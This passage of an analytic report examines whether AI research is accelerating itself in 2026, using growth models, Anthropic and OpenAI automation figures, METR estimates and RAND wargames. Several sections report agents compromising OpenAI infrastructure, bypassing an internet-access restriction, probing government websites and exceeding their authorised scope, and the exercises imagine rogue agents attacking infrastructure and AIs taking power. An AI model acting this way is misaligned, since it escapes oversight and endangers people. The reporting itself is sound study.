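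Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

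The first estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although too close to it for the data to show which side is right. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis also changed σ, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the correct measure.

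Better algorithms won't end the shortage of compute for experiments if useful experiments have to keep up with ever larger frontier models. They let researchers run each experiment with less compute, but Chan and colleagues point out that they also make frontier training more efficient by the same proportion. It would help more if automated researchers learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Researchers can already do this to some extent, but nobody knows the method's limits.

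Data might also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In AI research, mathematics and coding, models can generate attempts and check which ones work. Biology depends more on slow, expensive feedback from the real world, so an explosion in AI research might not bring equally fast progress there.

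### Tasks and processes that stay slow

If AI can do most research tasks but not all, the tasks left to people may still slow research down. On this point, Chan and colleagues rely on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a theoretical paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026). The paper's model links several areas of research, so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for further research. Together, these feedback loops can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

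According to Chan and colleagues, the model allows an explosion despite some hard-to-automate tasks if AI takes over both software and hardware research fast enough. This supports a software-only explosion only indirectly, because it also relies on hardware research, and better hardware needs factories. Chan and colleagues also have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

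The last friction is time. In Chan and colleagues' run, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would take only about 19 months. The equation therefore implies infinitely good software at that point, but Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down earlier.

Ord shows how much of this result comes from treating progress as a smooth flow. In reality, AI systems improve in rounds. A company builds a model, uses it in research and then builds a better one. If the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite improvement, so progress may still accelerate enormously, but it cannot become infinite.

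Infinite growth in a finite time requires rounds of improvement that shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined automated researchers doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

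Ord thinks real generation times are highly unlikely to shrink this way. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and developing a better method for the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of research and would soon run out. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while automation shortens the generations, then grow exponentially at a much higher rate, and eventually level off.

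In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling already takes only 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run. If training runs made every doubling take at least three months, the nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17, and progress would end up only 1.5 times faster than at the start. This calculation is pessimistic because a single run could combine several doublings. Companies can also keep improving a finished model without starting again, or reach the same capability with less training. Chan and colleagues do not know how far either method can go.

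Ord's argument also implies that a few months of data can't prove growth would become infinite, because that depends on the whole future relationship between software quality and its rate of improvement. He still counts accelerating returns as evidence for an explosion. Finite growth could also be dangerous, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

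Chan and colleagues describe a world after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether today's partial automation is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes progress speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power. The groups overlap. Whitfill, Wu and Basil Halperin, a co-author of Davidson's, worked on the Cunningham paper, and Davidson worked with Chan.

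Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and acceleration becomes self-sustaining if the result is above 1:

- The return to research is their counterpart to r, except that research effort includes computing power as well as labour. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5. They estimate it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, combined from many benchmarks.
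- The effect of capability on research effort is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

The threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one ECI point higher would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if that upgrade alone had made its research 15% more productive.

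For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, so the true figure would be even further below the threshold.

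They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but stress that this is a rough calculation. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the newest models probably add more per point than the older ones did. The threshold is also uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

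Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. AI might quickly improve one part of training, after which another part limits progress. If a piece of code uses its chips at 50% efficiency, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow, easily checked work such as coding and mathematics, and that it might not spread to the abilities that matter most to the wider economy.

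### Where governments and customers could enter

Chan and colleagues' equation has no term for armies, ministries, regulators or customers, but a government could still change the values in it. If a government allowed a company to use only half its chips for automated researchers, k would halve, and each doubling in the first run would take about 2.6 times as long. The nine doublings would then take about 45 months instead of 17. But r would stay the same and progress would still accelerate, so in this model a one-off limit delays an explosion without preventing it.

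Customers affect the pace of software progress if that progress needs more chips. In the extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI raises a company's revenue or the output of the whole economy, which pays for more computing power and data. Slow adoption by firms and agencies would then slow research too, because it would bring in less money for chips. This effect would be small if labour could easily replace chips in the laboratory. Otherwise, the slow institutions in the second account become part of the feedback loop.

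Cunningham and colleagues leave politics out of their equations, but they think it could stop an acceleration that is technically possible. They note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

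## How far AI research was automated at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) were doing much of the engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI. People still chose the research questions and judged the answers. Both companies have published figures, but most of these measure how much work AI does, which is only loosely related to the speed of progress.

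### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed its internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated research and development work on a scale that Epoch AI designed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

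Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy the solution by itself. Even when Claude leads, somebody at Anthropic still picks the task and checks the result.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work. It also notes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be a rating error if the company used the same method for both months, but the exact level is less reliable.

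The index doesn't measure speed either. Suppose that its percentages correspond to staff time, that the work Claude leads takes no staff time, and that collaboration halves the time for another 64% of the work. A hundred hours of work would then take 42 hours, making the staff 2.4 times as fast. If collaboration saved only a fifth of the time, they would be 1.6 times as fast. Neither figure includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

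The tasks AI hasn't sped up also matter more as the others take less time. If a tenth of the work stays as slow as before, the whole can speed up at most tenfold, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This limit is a reason for caution in extrapolating the index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. That would require the last tasks to be about as easy to automate as the first ones were.

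### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

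By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

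The record of human interventions is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and this figure leaves out tasks that failed despite help. More complex tasks also needed more steering, so the intern's multi-day tasks presumably need more still. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, which says "under human direction", but a system that often needs human intervention on tasks of this length is far from being able to build the next model alone.

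The agents mostly wrote code, and increasingly gave technical help and monitored training runs. Very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. One team that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments has stopped, apparently because agents now solve those problems. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown.

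### Open-ended research

Several of the researchers behind the sceptical position tested whether agents could do the part of research that people at these companies still do themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's write-ups as if they were conference submissions.

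The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, so the ideas were not the main problem. But they dismissed these directions after tests on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to seek reviews from other AI systems. Those systems never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

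A second attempt at one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's coding tool, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped run the study, though so did staff of the UK AI Security Institute. Blind review would avoid some of these problems, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that it is a poor test. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the one that was accepted.

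Stronger models have appeared since, so the result may already be out of date. If it still holds, agents can speed up a laboratory as long as people supply the research judgement, but a loop that runs without people would need the abilities these agents lacked.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It hired programmers to do a range of tasks and timed them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original mix, which included 66 tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds and a set of research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in terms of human working time, so a model with a three-hour horizon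 may need only minutes to do the work.

The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon at about two seconds for GPT-2 and three hours for GPT-5. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at about four months. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

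The newest points on this trend are the least reliable. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its present tasks. A model this capable solves almost all of those tasks, so its score depends on a handful of very long ones, and one more success or failure can shift the estimate by many hours. To fix this, METR would need new, longer tasks, and people would have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

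The trend is also weak evidence for a feedback loop, because it steepened before agents did much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in Epoch AI's capabilities index to April 2024. Epoch AI notes that both roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

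### Whether AI has made progress faster

Employee surveys have not settled how far AI research has been automated. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's employee survey offered little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

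Even an accurate survey of how much faster employees work would not show how much faster research progresses. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate and guesses that making labour five times as fast would be enough. By this guess, if the engineers had been right about their fourfold gain, progress would already have been close to twice as fast. The disagreement is about how much researchers can achieve without more chips, the same question on which Whitfill and Wu reached two incompatible answers.

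Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies a new model, reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the same card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at both companies' data that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and found little sign of an explosion. Results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat, although OpenAI's classifier had shown rising success on researchers' requests.

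On 5 November 2026, METR published the best outside evidence so far. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

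This doesn't necessarily contradict the September system card. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for three quarters of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.25 times its old pace, perhaps because of better training methods or more staff. AI multiplies that pace by 1.6, which is well short of a doubling. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

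The measured change also depends on where the new trend begins. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports two estimates that Anthropic made in the spring of 2026. Growth on the index rose by a factor of 1.86 when the company placed the break at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 when it placed the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. METR's estimate rests on more data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and Mowshowitz argues that those unreleased models show that the trend sped up. The public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend.

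Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team too. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access and free use of their models.

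Mowshowitz reads the result as several months ahead of AI 2027, but that holds only if AI caused nearly all of the speed-up. AI 2027's progress multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 2 from AI would correspond to a multiplier of 3, the scenario's value for January 2027. A speed-up of 1.6 would correspond to a multiplier of 2.2, which is between the scenario's values for early 2026 and January 2027 and therefore roughly on schedule. At the bottom of METR's range, the multiplier would be at most 1.6, about the scenario's value for early 2026.

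A doubled pace of research does not show that the feedback loop sustains itself, because a good tool can raise the speed once and leave it there. An intelligence explosion needs returns to research effort above 1. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR's report, thought that the gains had not reached that threshold but were probably approaching it. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but new information had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

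### Pauses inside the laboratories

Both companies also interrupted some of this work in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, it shut down its model-training service on 20 July, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

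Two weeks is about a tenth of the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues allow for a doubling of software quality, so such a pause barely changes their calculation. Partial restrictions may do even less. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on its new model Astra to high-security environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. But researchers used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model therefore mostly changes which models the laboratory trains, unless the restriction also covers the chips.

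Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October, so any lasting effect of these measures was too small to prevent the doubling.

OpenAI's second pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Agents need tools to write code and run experiments,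 so the pause also took OpenAI's most capable models out of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI could still use weaker models for research, and the effect on its pace depends on how much worse they are.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers and costs revenue, but does not by itself stop a laboratory from using the model for research.

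These delays came from inside OpenAI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist was hoping for an industry-wide slowdown at the time. In AI 2027, nobody interrupts training like this before autumn 2027, when AI is already doing nearly all the research. OpenAI's first pause lasted weeks. To end the second, the company must be confident in its additional safeguards, a condition it set itself.

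## RAND's AGI scenarios and crisis exercises

In AI 2027, research sets the pace and governments react to it. RAND, which advises governments, usually starts from their point of view. Some of its AGI scenarios describe the world after AGI has arrived, and others put officials into a crisis that AI has just caused. The designers decide in advance how quickly AI improves, either by leaving out dates or by choosing the length of each turn in an exercise.

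### Eight futures without dates

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight worlds that could follow from AGI, sorted by how many actors are developing it and who gains from it.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
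| One actor in the lead | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

None of the eight futures has a date. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list a plan's assumptions and choose signposts for detecting when one is failing. They assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, then add further assumptions for each future, but they don't assume a year of arrival. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. They also wanted breadth, since Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team had already published detailed scenarios.

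The axes came partly from interviews with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The interviewees saw draft scenarios that were mainly about whether humanity would manage to govern AGI, but they repeatedly raised the question of how many actors would have the technology. They also disliked the idea that the United States would simply win or lose. Centralisation was also a useful axis because governments can influence it, for example through export controls on chips. Speed did not become an axis, although Pavel and colleagues think AGI would be more disruptive if it arrived quickly, because governments would have little time to adapt.

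Three of the futures treat adoption differently. In The New '90s, American companies develop AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government, which controls the technology because AGI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. Rivals are more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. Pavel and colleagues suggest that rivals may lag because they lack chips, fail to steal American models or find no alternative technical approach. A chip shortage could slow both development and use, but the other two reasons explain a late start better than slow adoption.

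Authoritarian Advantage comes closest to the second account, in which institutions set the pace. China leads in putting AGI to commercial and social use, and it gains influence abroad by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. The United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. Pavel and colleagues assume that central control helps China manage the disruption, while privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation could slow adoption in democracies. They do not estimate how long the delay would be.

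The AGI Coup is the only one of the eight futures in which automated AI research drives events, as it does in AI 2027. Adoption is also very fast. Companies use AI for AI research, and capabilities grow rapidly until the systems are clearly superhuman. Armed forces rush to deploy them because cautious organisations fall behind. People hand over more and more authority until a coalition of AIs is the dominant power.

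Most of the futures therefore include some adoption, but institutions usually adopt AGI "rapidly" or "quickly", with no mention of budget cycles or security tests. The Corked Bottle is a partial exception, because its armed forces have trouble testing whether AGI is safe and reliable. Adoption hardly matters in Mushroom Cloud Computing, where China fears that an American lead in AI will leave it permanently weaker and considers radical action, such as threatening Taiwan. That fear could start a war whatever the technology can do.

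In the coalition future, adoption also affects research. American firms, universities and agencies put AGI to use quickly, and the benefits attract money for further development. Pavel and colleagues call this a significant assumption. If AGI brought in too little revenue, private investors might stop paying for it and the government would have to fund it instead. A separate RAND model of competing blocs treats AI quality and the extent of deployment as separate quantities. In some of its runs, advanced AI speeds up AI research directly, while in others widespread use funds more investment. RAND can represent both accounts, but there is no comparison of them in the eight futures.

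Other security scenarios also leave the date of AGI open. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. At a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Canadian government fixed the year at 2030 and varied how far AI had progressed by then, from almost no improvement to superintelligence. This let about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives compare different speeds of development. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who describe the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*, list slow adoption as a risk to a country's economic and military position. They also expect that even if AI stopped improving, existing systems would go on transforming the economy for years, much as electricity did.

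### Two turns in two hours

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much more precise about time. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where senior officials agree on advice for the President. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert describes a crisis, and the players discuss what to do. In a second turn, they learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The exercise takes two hours, and players need no preparation.

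Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain this design in *Infinite Potential*, an after-action report from the series. They doubt that the United States can prepare for AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because AGI's effects are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop as crises force a response, so they start the exercise with a crisis and ask what the government would wish it had prepared. They kept the exercise short so that they could run it many times with people from different backgrounds.

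The events take place 12 to 18 months after the day of play. Smith and colleagues chose this period because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to know what a crisis might look like soon. Players assume that technology and world politics are otherwise about the same as today. This rules out much institutional change before the crisis, since a ministry that needs two years to buy and test a model would not have it yet. Although security analysts wrote the exercises, they combine a sudden jump in AI capability with a government that has barely adapted.

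Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios, and says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. The results are therefore better evidence of what officials and analysts would want in a crisis than of how likely the crisis is.

### Two Moonshots

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

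Both timetables are claims, so players could question whether to believe them. They wanted the government to be able to check what AI systems can do, in the United States and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build them. They also debated what was holding those companies back, and often called for capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would speed up the development of AGI more directly than its use by government agencies.

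The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues found would require the government to bypass its normal processes.

This finding matters to the dispute about pace because beliefs about AI research can change how institutions behave. A president who expects an intelligence explosion within months, rather than decades of slow diffusion, has a reason to suspend purchasing rules that would otherwise take two years to follow. AI 2027 relies on this reaction when frightened governments in Washington and Beijing waive regulations, and the exercises make that part of its plot somewhat more believable.

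The exercises do not show that the bypass would work, because players only had to recommend it, not find the money, write the contract or defend it in court. Not every player wanted to go faster. Those who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues also describe a pattern among people whose views differed from the start. To learn how much the deadline itself matters, RAND could give some groups a 12-month Chinese programme and others a five-year one.

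### One week in Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario leaves even less time. In its first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later in the story, when players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

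Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Their figures add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only the last run was played entirely by officials. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of people who study such decisions for a living, although some players had held very senior posts.

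Players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents could spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so players asked for a way to identify the source of an AI attack quickly. They also looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

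Other requests included:

- a way to shut down specific vehicles, robots and control systems, together with the companies that make or run them
- backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care
- secure communications, since the agents might have compromised ordinary networks
- a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up before any crisis
- a means of attacking the agents, with suggestions ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons

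Almost everything on this list would have to be in place before the first turn, because a government could not install shutdown switches or build backup systems within a week. Players also recognised that they would depend on private companies for much of their information. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, it was OpenAI that discovered its own agents' part.

Similar delays occurred in later exercises. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members. Criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and in the second turn an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download. Without agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis, the officials spent time debating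 what they were facing. International negotiations were too slow to help. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten further American exercises, in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which a government also needs to have in place before an outbreak.

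### Games in which players develop the AI

In a Day After exercise, the AI has already changed the world when play begins. In Intelligence Rising, a game designed by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities, players help develop it. Some play political leaders and their advisers, while others run technology companies. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a game lasts about four hours. Each round represents two years, and games often cover 10 to 14 years.

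The game is about "radically transformative AI", which the designers define as AI that could change most important parts of life in practically irreversible ways. Shahar Avin began work on the game after playing a small AI role-play in 2017 that "did not end well". In the early version, players could try almost anything, an expert facilitator decided what happened, and play usually continued until transformative AI emerged. The designers later wrote rules for each actor's powers, the available research and random events. CSER says these rules made games more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

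AI progress in the game therefore depends on the players' choices, within research paths that the designers have set. Players can also try to stop a rival. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises a study of facilitators' experiences by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues. Technology companies in the game generally end up in a race, and they often stress safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes slow AI down by using military force, including war, to prevent the leader from deploying its system.

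The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises to prepare AI 2027, which gives readers a finished course of events. Choosing a turn length for any exercise based on that scenario is difficult because research keeps speeding up. In March 2027, when AI makes algorithms improve four times faster, a three-month turn covers a year of ordinary algorithmic progress. In September, at 50 times the normal speed, it covers more than 12 years. If turns stay the same length, governments have to deal with far more change in each move.

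### How the format affects the timetable

A two-year government purchase, like the defence ministry's logistics trial described earlier, would look very different in each format.

| Format | Time covered | Who decides how fast AI improves | What happens to a two-year purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 2025 to 2030 | The authors | It is still under way when AI research takes off |
| RAND's eight futures | No dates | Nobody, because the authors assume that AGI arrives | Its length has no effect on the outcome |
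| Robot Insurgency | One week, 12 to 18 months from now | The designers, before play begins | It is no use in the crisis |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 10 to 14 years | The players, within the designers' rules | It fits into one round |

Dates make a narrative easy to check. The members of the AI Futures Project found that claims about the future are often too vague, so they tried to be concrete, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But readers may mistake one path for a firm forecast, so the project later added its note about 2027.

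The eight futures that Pavel and colleagues describe have no dates, so they stay usable when forecasts change, as Kokotajlo's has several times since AI 2027 appeared. An official can use them to judge whether a policy would help if China led in AGI, but not whether there is time to carry it out. Export controls and training AI specialists for a ministry can therefore look equally useful, even though the controls might take effect within a year and training enough specialists could take a decade.

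An exercise that starts after the breakthrough tends to lead players to recommend preparation. Players in Robot Insurgency have a week to respond, so they ask for plans and equipment that the government should already have. That advice may well be right, but it is partly a result of the exercise's design. The exercise also cannot show whether officials would have noticed the danger and acted during the years before the attack.

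Fixed turns can obscure the difference in speed between laboratories and governments, because a company and a ministry that each act once per round respond to events at the same pace unless the rules provide for a difference. OpenBrain goes from Agent-1 to superintelligence in about two years. This could fit into one round of Intelligence Rising, and a government might not get its next move until superintelligence had arrived. With one-month rounds, the same government would have more than 20 chances to intervene, but a full game would take days.

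RAND could test how much time pressure matters by changing only the time between turns. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with better tools for identifying the attacker, stronger infrastructure or ready-made response plans. If they also gave some groups six months between turns instead of a week, they could distinguish requests prompted by the threat itself from those prompted by lack of time.

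## The argument that adoption matters more than invention

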